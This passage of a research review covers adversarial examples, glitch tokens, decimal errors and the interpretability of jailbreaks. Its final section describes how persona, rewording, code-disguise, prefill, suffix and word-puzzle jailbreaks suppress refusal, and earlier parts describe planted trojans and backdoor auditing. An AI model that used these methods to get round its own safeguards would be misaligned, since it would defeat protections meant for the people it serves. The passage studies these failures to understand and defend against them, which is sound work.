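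The evidence from real images has a similar limitation. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. For every successful attack, they measured how far it also pushed the eight classes that were neither its source nor its target, and compared this with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. However, in two dimensions any shift in the activations affects all ten classes in closely related ways, so some of the correlation comes from the small number of dimensions. The network with the two-dimensional layer also classified only 58.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 89.3% for ten dimensions. The correlation describes how successful attacks affect the other classes, not how many attacks succeed.

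Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can squeeze a network's activations into fewer dimensions even without a narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened it, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it may matter most where a network is short of capacity.

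### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

In late 2026 several researchers questioned how common this kind of packing is. One reason to believe in superposition was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the best-known examples.

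Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things to save space. Larger versions split these coarse concepts into more specific ones.

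Cammarata reports something similar for language models. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation is included.

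Other work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

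There is some dispute about how simple this makes the networks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (piece of text) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

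These findings weaken the case that networks routinely store unrelated concepts in the same neuron, but they do much less to weaken superposition as an explanation for attacks. In a transformer, the neurons add their outputs to a shared set of activations that usually has fewer dimensions than each layer has neurons. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, each layer has 1,536 neurons but only 384 shared dimensions, so the neurons' output directions would have to overlap even if each neuron represented only one concept. The same holds for the class directions in the final layer of the standard ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions.

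Averages over ordinary inputs are also weak evidence about the worst case. In the pentagon example, the harmful combination occurs in 0.25% of inputs, well within Shone and Dunlap's 1%, and an attacker would use only those inputs. These attacks may also depend on many weak activations, for which Cammarata's estimates are least certain.

Researchers could run a direct test by attacking both the original InceptionV1 and the improved version, which have the same size and training data. If packing unrelated features together is a major cause of vulnerability, and the improved version does less of it, that version should be noticeably harder to fool. If both are equally easy to fool, non-robust features would look like the better explanation, because a network can use them even when it stores unrelated features separately.

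### Defences that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies a different repair, and each also implies that some other plausible repair will disappoint:

| Cause of the error | Repair that should help | Repair that should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Removing the brittle patterns from the training images | More photographs of the same kind |
| Superposition | More dimensions for the same number of features | More photographs of the same kind |
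| A faulty concept of the object | Photographs of the object in the situations where the concept fails | More dimensions with the same photographs |

The table omits adversarial training because all three explanations predict that it helps, so its success doesn't favour any of them. It can discourage a network from using brittle patterns, force it to pack fewer features, or supply the rare cases that its concept gets wrong. The first two explanations also predict that it can reduce accuracy, because the network has to give up patterns that predict the label or features that it could otherwise have stored.

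Ilyas and colleagues tested the repair in the first row. They started with a network that had already gone through adversarial training. For each training photograph *x*, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it to minimise

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖,

where x_r is the altered photograph and *g* gives the robust network's activations just before its answer. The result keeps the features of *x* that the robust network uses, while any others come from the unrelated photograph and no longer predict the label. New networks trained on these images in the ordinary way were accurate on normal photographs and also resisted attacks fairly well. When the researchers built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new networks were accurate but had almost no resistance. This control matters because it shows that rebuilding the images doesn't produce robustness by itself.

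The method's drawback as a practical defence is that someone must first train a robust network by other means. Its results are strong evidence for non-robust features, but they don't rule out superposition. A network trained on images with fewer useful patterns has less to store, so it may also pack its features less tightly.

To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the data and the number of dimensions independently. A bigger network may use the extra space to learn more features, so increasing its size is not enough. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the number of features grows with a model's capacity, so that packing persists in large models. They also cite evidence that larger models are only slightly more robust. A fairer test would be to widen one layer of a real classifier, check that the number of features stayed about the same, and measure how many attacks succeed.

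### Finding a fault whose cause is known

Disputes like this are hard to settle because nobody knows the cause of an error in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating a fault on purpose and checking whether a diagnostic tool finds it.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested a tool of their own in this way. It starts with a list of named concepts, each with a direction in the network's activations that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. When the network misclassifies an image, the tool looks for a small shift along these directions that would correct the answer. In outline, it replaces the activations *h* with

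h′ = h + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …,

where each *v* is a concept's direction and each *s* is the amount of that concept to add or remove. A large positive amount suggests that the network failed to detect enough of the concept, and a large negative amount suggests that the concept misled it. In the earlier mushroom example, the tool might correct the answer by removing "shopping basket", which would point to the basket as the cause.

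Abid and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a misleading correlation of this sort, and the tool needed only one misclassified image to identify the correlation as the cause. They also applied the tool to two medical tasks, where clinicians confirmed that its findings about the models' mistakes were useful. The planted correlations are better evidence, because clinicians can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is the actual reason for the network's mistake.

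The tool can only find causes on its list. Non-robust features will not be there, because people don't notice them and have no names for them. Superposition could also lead the tool to the wrong concept. In the pentagon, each unit of shift along A raises the readouts of B and E by 0.309, so adding A might correct an answer that depended on B.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a broader benchmark by planting 12 trojans of three types in image classifiers. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network respond wrongly to a particular trigger, such as classifying anything with a certain sticker on it as a fish. A tool does well on the benchmark if it helps people discover the trigger.

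Many tools explain a network's behaviour on a given set of images, so they can't reveal a trigger that never appears in the set. Casper and colleagues suggest that this is partly why such tools have seldom found previously unknown bugs. To show how difficult the benchmark is, they used 16 tools of one common kind, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. They then tried seven feature-synthesis methods, which generate images from scratch to strongly activate part of the network, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them.

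The closest recent work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), studies language models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, including backdoors (also called trojans). Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the model before that training, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This requires a clean earlier copy of the model. KataGo has no such copy for its misjudgement of rings, because no version judged rings correctly before the developers began training on them.

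Trojans also differ from most of the faults exploited in Go, which seem to involve approximated concepts rather than an extra rule with a definite trigger. A benchmark for diagnosing exploits would need planted approximations, such as the earlier mushroom network's reliance on pale pixels. Researchers would give a tool that network but no photographs taken under coloured lamps. The tool would pass if it identified the rule and predicted that the rule would fail under a yellow lamp.

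## Language models: undertrained tokens and misread numbers

Some language models behave erratically when a prompt contains a particular string, because training barely changed the numbers that represent it. Others used to rank 9.11 above 9.8, possibly because they processed the numbers as dates or Bible verses. Nobody introduced these faults deliberately, but their causes are unusually easy to investigate.

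A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single bytes, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough, often more than 100,000 tokens.

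The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, in a table with one row per token. The network receives no other information about the token, so it has to learn the rest, including the spelling, from the contexts where the token appears. An output table then turns the network's final activations into a probability for every possible next token. Some models use one table for both purposes (tied weights), and others use two (untied weights).

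### Tokens missing from the training data

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often from different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's sample but missing from the training data gets its own token, but the model never learns how to process that token.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described strange tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3. They named their post after the best-known one, a Reddit username. Some tokens led GPT-3 to insult the user. Many made its answers vary even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token and so should give the same answer every time. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), many of the 141 tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list never occur in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public imitation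 of GPT-2's training data.

What happens to the embedding of an unseen token depends on how developers train the model. Many use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the tables are untied and the token never appears, nothing counteracts the shrinkage, and after *T* steps the embedding's length is

‖e(T)‖ = ‖e(0)‖ × (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ),

where η is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.004% of the length, which halves it about every 17,000 steps.

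*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, whose training data is public. The model has 251 embeddings close to zero, and 250 of them have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, about what the formula predicts. None of the 251 tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while every token that did appear had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is a tiny part of the full data, but a token that appeared even a few times in the full data would probably not have an embedding length in such a narrow cluster.

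These embeddings carry almost no information. Many current models rescale the activations before each layer, but a safety term in the formula typically keeps them from enlarging a tiny vector more than 1,000 times, so a few trillionths become a few billionths at most. The network therefore receives practically the same input for all 250 tokens and can't tell them apart. This is a plain case of an absent concept, so the repair should be new data or a new input.

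Tied weights prevent the shrinkage because training adjusts every row of the output table at each step, including the rows of tokens that never come next. But these updates only teach the model to avoid producing those tokens, not what they mean in a prompt.

### Finding them from the weights

In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo devised a way to find undertrained tokens without testing the whole vocabulary. For models with untied weights, their indicator is the length of the input embedding, and short embeddings are suspicious. For tied weights, they compare each token's vector with those of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. In outline, the indicator is the cosine distance

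d = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖),

where *e* is the token's vector and *u* is the average vector of the unused tokens. A small distance is suspicious, because training pushes the output vectors of all tokens that never occur in much the same direction.

Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens and keep those it fails to reproduce. Across the models they studied, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely undertrained.

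The link between frequency and embedding length also holds in newer models. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rises from 0.78 for tokens that occur about once in 180 million to 1.11 for those that occur about once in 5,600, then falls slightly for the most common ones. The study also includes a test with a known answer, because thirteen byte values can never occur in valid text under UTF-8, the standard encoding. In all four models examined, the high-valued bytes with unusually short embeddings were exactly these thirteen.

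Some faulty tokens have unusually long embeddings, so a search for short ones would miss them. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Lennart Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". It returned a different word, which apparently means "people" in Malayalam. GPT-5's weights are secret, so Finke examined the embeddings of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which has the same tokenizer. About 936 were very short, mostly those of reserved tokens and unusable bytes, but a number of odd tokens, including some in Abkhaz, had unusually long ones. Since GPT-5's answer was close in meaning to the right one, it had apparently learned roughly what the token means but not which characters it stands for. This looks more like an approximated concept than an absent one.

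### Recent models

Liu, Sun and colleagues examined 291 public repositories of open models and counted tokens that ordinary text could produce but whose embeddings were shorter than one millionth. They found at least one in 67 repositories, or 23%. All 67 were among the 190 with untied weights, and none of the 101 with tied weights had any, as the explanation based on weight decay predicts. Tied models may still have undertrained tokens, but their embeddings don't shrink to almost zero. The affected strings include pieces of Telugu and Basque words, Mongolian words in Cyrillic script, and fragments of code.

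These tokens can also interfere with further training. In models that replace some or all attention layers with gated recurrent ones, a near-zero embedding can produce an enormous gradient. Training software commonly limits update size by dividing all gradients by their combined length. If one gradient exceeds about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, its square is too large for a 32-bit number, the computed length becomes infinite, and the division turns every gradient into zero. When the researchers trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, the model learned nothing from about 20% of batches for this reason, and no error message appeared. Limiting the embedding table's gradients separately, which takes three lines of code, fixed the problem and brought the affected embeddings back from near zero in one step.

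For the leading closed models of 2026, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. But the Claude report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes the model continuing the user's text when given a short prompt of ordinary words. Those words are common in any training set, so this is a different fault from undertrained tokens.

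### Repairs that follow from the diagnosis

Developers can prevent much of the problem by preparing the tokenizer's training text and the model's training data in the same way, as Land and Bartolo recommend. They can also make the tokenizer's training text less repetitive. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of the undertrained tokens in the code model StarCoder2 were variable names or parts of them. It proposes preventing large code repositories from dominating the choice of tokens.

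For a finished model, the diagnosis suggests encoding the same text with other tokens that the network has learned. The simplest way is to delete the merge rule that creates the faulty token. Tang and colleagues found that this fixed 37% of faulty tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the faulty token "rastructure", so deleting the rule for "rastructure" also splits "Infrastructure". Their own method, GlitchPatch, keeps the merge rules and replaces a faulty token only when it appears in the final sequence. It searches for the combination of normal tokens with which the model performs best.

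They compared it with three repairs that work inside the network, on ten models:

| Repair | What it changes | Tokens fixed | Tokens fixed, repetition test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in intermediate layers | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| GlitchEdit | The faulty token's embedding | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.7% | 68.3% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that the network receives | 85.1% | 82.2% |

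The main column uses a loose definition, under which a token is faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary is faulty, far more than in Land and Bartolo's study. Many of these tokens are probably not undertrained, because a model can use a word well and still miscount its letters.

GlitchPatch's results are good evidence that the choice of token causes many of the failures, because the text stays the same and only its division into tokens changes. But the method chose its replacements using the same three kinds of question that measured its success, though worded differently, and some of the gain may come from token combinations that are easier to spell or count. On tasks closer to normal use, such as copying text and completing names in code, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Researchers could test whether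 undertraining is the cause by comparing the gain for tokens with very short embeddings with the gain for the rest. If it is, the first group should benefit much more.

### Why 9.11 might seem larger than 9.8

In 2024 the research lab Transluce studied the decimal error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The lab had generated descriptions for all 458,752 neurons in the model's MLP layers and built an interface for inspecting and suppressing them. When the model compared 9.8 with 9.11, neurons tied to dates and Bible verses were active. Both associations favour the wrong answer, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the American calendar and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Suppressing these neurons made the model compare decimals more accurately.

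This suggests that the model probably had some representation of which number was larger, but that reading the numbers as dates or verses outweighed it. If the model had no working way to compare decimals, switching off some of its neurons would be unlikely to create one.

A correct answer after the intervention is weak evidence by itself, though, because the question has only two possible answers and almost any disturbance might switch the model from one to the other. For example, an intervention that merely made the model favour shorter decimals would correct its answer when comparing 9.8 with 9.11, but make it wrong when comparing 9.8 with 9.91. A proper test therefore needs many pairs where the shorter decimal is larger and many where it is smaller. It also needs a comparison with suppressing the same number of unrelated neurons.

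The labels also warrant some caution. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Transluce's system scores each neuron's description by how well it predicts the neuron's activity, but doesn't test the titles of neuron groups, which are generated summaries of those descriptions. Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron doesn't show what the neuron contributes to a comparison.

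One user, commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, described a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r, and neurons for currency, as in "Rs" for rupees, were active. When those neurons were suppressed, Llama correctly answered two. This is one anecdote about one word, but it suggests that the method can be useful for other errors.

### Rival explanations and a later study

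The model may instead have a faulty rule for decimals. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization. The tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and according to the survey, the model compares the last tokens as whole numbers. That rule works for prices, which all have two decimal places, but can fail when the lengths differ. The model would then be approximating the concept of decimal value, and training on decimals of unequal length should help more than suppressing date neurons.

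Levy and Geva provide some indirect support in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). They asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units and 3% of those that differed in the tens, and they found no significant effect of how close the numbers were. They conclude that the model represents numbers digit by digit and not as positions on a scale. Such a model would have to line up the decimal places correctly before comparing two decimals, but their comparisons did not include decimals. The two explanations could also both be true, since comparing the last parts as whole numbers is correct for dates and verse numbers.

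Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same error in the same model and found that it depended on the prompt's format. The model answered incorrectly when the prompt used "Q:" and "A:" but correctly in a simpler format. Copying the output of layer 10's attention heads from the successful run into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction produced the error. This also suggests that the model can compare the numbers but something, here the format, overrides the result. Steering eight neurons that had seemed to respond to the failing format did not help. Sandoval had not chosen them for any link to dates or verses, so this failure doesn't refute Transluce's account.

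The study is weak evidence, however. It reports 1,000 trials per format, but at temperature 0 these are nearly the same trial repeated 1,000 times. Its appendix gives the "Q:" and "A:" layout as the format that always works, but the main text reports that it always fails. Sandoval tested only five pairs of numbers, and the repair worked on one of the two pairs that the model got wrong.

Those five pairs are still informative because comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers gives the wrong answer for all five. The model made this error on 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11, but in both formats it correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. If these results are reliable, the model doesn't always follow the whole-number rule. They are also evidence against the model generally reading decimals as dates, since 8.12 and 3.25 would be the later dates.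 Transluce's diagnosis remains plausible, but nobody seems to have used it to predict which pairs will fail.

### Why these faults are easier to study

Researchers can list the inputs that might cause these failures. Tang and colleagues tested all 248,320 tokens in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, and anyone can generate every pair of decimals up to a chosen length. Go positions can't be listed this way, so nobody can be sure of having found every ring of stones that KataGo misjudges.

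An undertrained token's fault also lies in a known place, one row of the embedding table, which the network uses before it combines the token with anything else. Researchers can inspect the row, replace it or avoid it. The location of the decimal error is less clear, because Transluce traced it to particular neurons and Sandoval traced it to the attention heads of one layer.

A table of replacements can last until the developers change the model, because users can't add tokens to the model's vocabulary. KataGo's developers, by contrast, faced an adversary that could be retrained, and it found another kind of ring each time they covered one. When a model does change, the table has to be rebuilt, which took Tang and colleagues at most about two hours on eight processors.

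Undertrained tokens can still help an attacker. When Tang and colleagues inserted faulty tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, and GlitchPatch reduced this to 6.1%. But an attacker who can no longer use these tokens can reword the request instead, and no table can list every possible wording.

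## Jailbreaks: whether the model fails to recognise harm

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Developers teach refusal in safety training, after the model has learned language from an enormous body of text (pretraining) and has learned to follow instructions.

Jailbreaks differ from the exploits against game programs because the model's answer can be fluent, accurate and exactly what the user wanted. The model may fail to apply the concept "this request is harmful" to a disguised request, or it may apply the concept and still not refuse. In the second case, teaching it to recognise more kinds of harm would do little to help.

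### Two proposed causes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks. One is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it never saw while learning to refuse. The other is competing objectives. The model is also trained to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these goals conflict with safety.

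Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests tested. In one attack, they reversed the instructions that created the conflict between goals and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. GPT-4 then gave no restricted answers, so the conflict itself seems to matter, not just the prompt's length or strangeness.

Competing objectives correspond to an outweighed concept. Mismatched generalisation could be either of two faults. The model's concept of harm may fail on unusual inputs, which would make it an approximated concept. Or the concept may work on those inputs, but safety training connected it to refusal only for ordinary requests, which would leave it unused on unusual ones. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, suggest that the second fault explains some jailbreaks. Wei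 and colleagues saw only the models' outputs, which can't distinguish the two faults.

### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked inside 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated

r = (average of *h* over harmful instructions) − (average of *h* over harmless instructions),

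where *h* is the vector of activations at one layer and one token. They took the activations at the markers that a chat program inserts after the user's message, calculated a candidate *r* for every layer and marker, and kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate examples.

Removing this direction from the activations at every layer and token made the models mostly stop refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The models' decision to refuse therefore depends on this direction, which a probe alone could not have shown.

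What the direction represents is less certain. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of what it does, but acknowledge that it might encode "harm" or "danger".

Later work found other directions that can each control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of them. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that lack necessary information. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same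 effect, as the model refused more harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for clarification.

Removing a direction had a more selective effect than adding one. With the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. Refusal therefore seems to have a shared component and several specialised ones, and Joad and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' sparse features.

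### Separating harm from refusal

To test whether a model represents harm separately from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that it accepts or harmless ones that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds, along with harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They compared the activations at two places, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the markers that follow it.

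At the final marker, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so a harmful request that it accepted looked like a harmless one. Requests clustered by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, so Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from there and compared it with the refusal direction from the final marker.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse it. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

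This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal, so the direction could produce that answer whatever the model had concluded about the request. When a reader raised a similar point, the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely.

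Zhao and colleagues found that some of the jailbreaks they examined reduced the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed how it classified those requests internally. In both cases the model still represents harm, but this no longer leads it to refuse.

### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

A year earlier, Ball and colleagues had tested a wider range of jailbreaks, and their results seem to suggest the opposite. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four chat models (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). They built a harm direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions with similar wording, then measured how closely the activations at the end of each prompt matched it. Successful jailbreaks lowered the match substantially in most models, but much less in MPT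 7B.

But jailbreak types with larger drops did not consistently succeed more often. One of the types with the largest drops succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, a type that assigns the model a persona succeeded on 97% of requests with a fairly small drop. Ball and colleagues measured the drop only on successful attempts, so they couldn't check whether it was smaller when the same jailbreak failed.

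Much of the conflict between Ball and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues may come from where Ball's team measured harm. They took their main harm direction at the tag that ends the instruction, where other work finds mostly a refusal signal. Part of the drop in "harm" may therefore have been a drop in refusal, which every successful jailbreak should produce. To address this, they repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole instruction. The drops remained but were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. Some jailbreaks therefore probably do weaken the harm signal, but by less than the main result suggests.

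The same distinction can reconcile two findings about adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish that an optimisation program finds and an attacker adds to a request. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that such suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harm. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix heavily suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that contribute most to that direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the suffix present they attended to the suffix instead. Both findings can be true if the suffix blocks refusal without affecting recognition of harm, although Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix on one small model.

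*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar results on Qwen2.5-7B. It also extracted directions from the model's replies to test whether the signals return once the model has started writing.

| Request | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
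| Harmful, asked directly | High | High | High |
| Harmful, with a persona for the model | High | Low | High |
| Harmful, reworded | Low | High | High |
| Harmful, disguised as code | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless | Low | Low | Low |

This evidence suggests that the persona stops the model from refusing a request it still recognises as harmful, while disguising the request as code stops it from recognising the harm. If so, the model fails to refuse in both cases, but for different reasons.

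The reworded requests are harder to interpret. Rewording can change what a request means, so there may be less harm to recognise, and a human reader might miss it too. It's also odd that the model complies despite a high refusal signal, since Arditi and colleagues could trigger refusals by raising such a signal. Chua and colleagues focused on a late layer where harm and refusal are easiest to tell apart. They did not choose it for its influence on the model's decision, so the signal there may predict the model's behaviour poorly.

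The recovery during the reply should also be interpreted cautiously. The harm direction for replies is the difference between harmful and harmless text that the model has written, so any harmful reply should score high on it, even if the model only represents the text's subject and doesn't classify it as harmful. Chua and colleagues also measured each kind of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token.

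### A request recognised too late

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku almost token by token. They replaced parts of the model with sparse features and graphed how these features influence each other and the next word.

When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and for making things activate a feature for making a bomb. That feature activates features for harmful requests in general, which then activate features for refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining and that later training connects them to the general features. If so, a disguised request can succeed by not activating the specific features.

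The jailbreak presented the word "bomb" only as a puzzle for the model to solve. The model wrote the answer correctly without using a feature for the whole word. Separate groups of features each promoted some of the letters, but nothing combined them, so the model did not represent the concept of a bomb until it had written the word.

Writing the word did not make the model refuse either. Two features related to harmful requests or refusal became active, but at only about 30% and 10% of their strength for the direct question. The model now represented both a bomb and a request for instructions, but it had not connected them. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point, with ten times the strength it reached later. The features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse at once. Activating more general bomb features never made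 refusal the most likely outcome.

The connection formed only when the model restated the request in its own reply. Its features for making a bomb then reached about 80% of the strength they have when the question is asked directly, but the probability of an immediate refusal was still only about 5%. The concept was present, but the model's tendency to keep its reply consistent and grammatical outweighed it. The model mostly continued the sentence it had started, and it refused at the beginning of the next one. This short exchange therefore involved at least two of the four faults.

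In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) used such a graph to predict a mistake that nobody had looked for. They examined a similar prompt with a weaker disguise, which Haiku refused. They had expected the same chain of features as for the direct question, but the features for making a bomb played no part, which implied that the word "make" hardly mattered. They therefore kept the disguise but asked how to detect a bomb. Haiku refused this harmless question too, answering as though the user had asked how to build one. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and could not find what had triggered the refusal.

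A graph of active features shows why the model produced a word but not why a refusal failed to start, which is a particular limitation for studying jailbreaks. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) tries to address this by scoring each safety feature partly on how strongly a jailbreak suppresses it, so that inactive features can count too. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the mechanism in one jailbreak may not apply to others.

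### Unused or outweighed

A model that represents harm may still comply because the harm signal has no influence on its reply, or because other influences outweigh it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested these explanations with a prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

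A probe at the end of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1 to the requests that the model answered after the attack. The model had built a strong representation of harm and complied anyway. As Kwon points out, the attack couldn't have lowered this score, because a language model processes text in order and words added after the prompt can't change the activations within it. The pattern held in four models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, and the attack also worked on a model with 14 billion. But the probe depends on familiar phrasing, and its average score fell to 0.49 on harmful requests written in a different style.

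Kwon then weakened the attack until the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The strength of the harm signal somewhat predicted which requests the model refused, which it shouldn't if the signal had no influence. When a refused request was paired with an answered one, the refused request had the higher harm score in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the layer. The length of the request and the number of alarming words barely predicted refusal.

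An intervention supports the same reading. Under the full attack, adding the harm direction to the activations during the reply restored refusals on 48% of requests. Random directions of the same size restored them on 14% on average, although individual directions ranged from 0% to 60%. The effect came from the first half of the short stretch of reply that Kwon examined, and adding the direction only in the second half did little.

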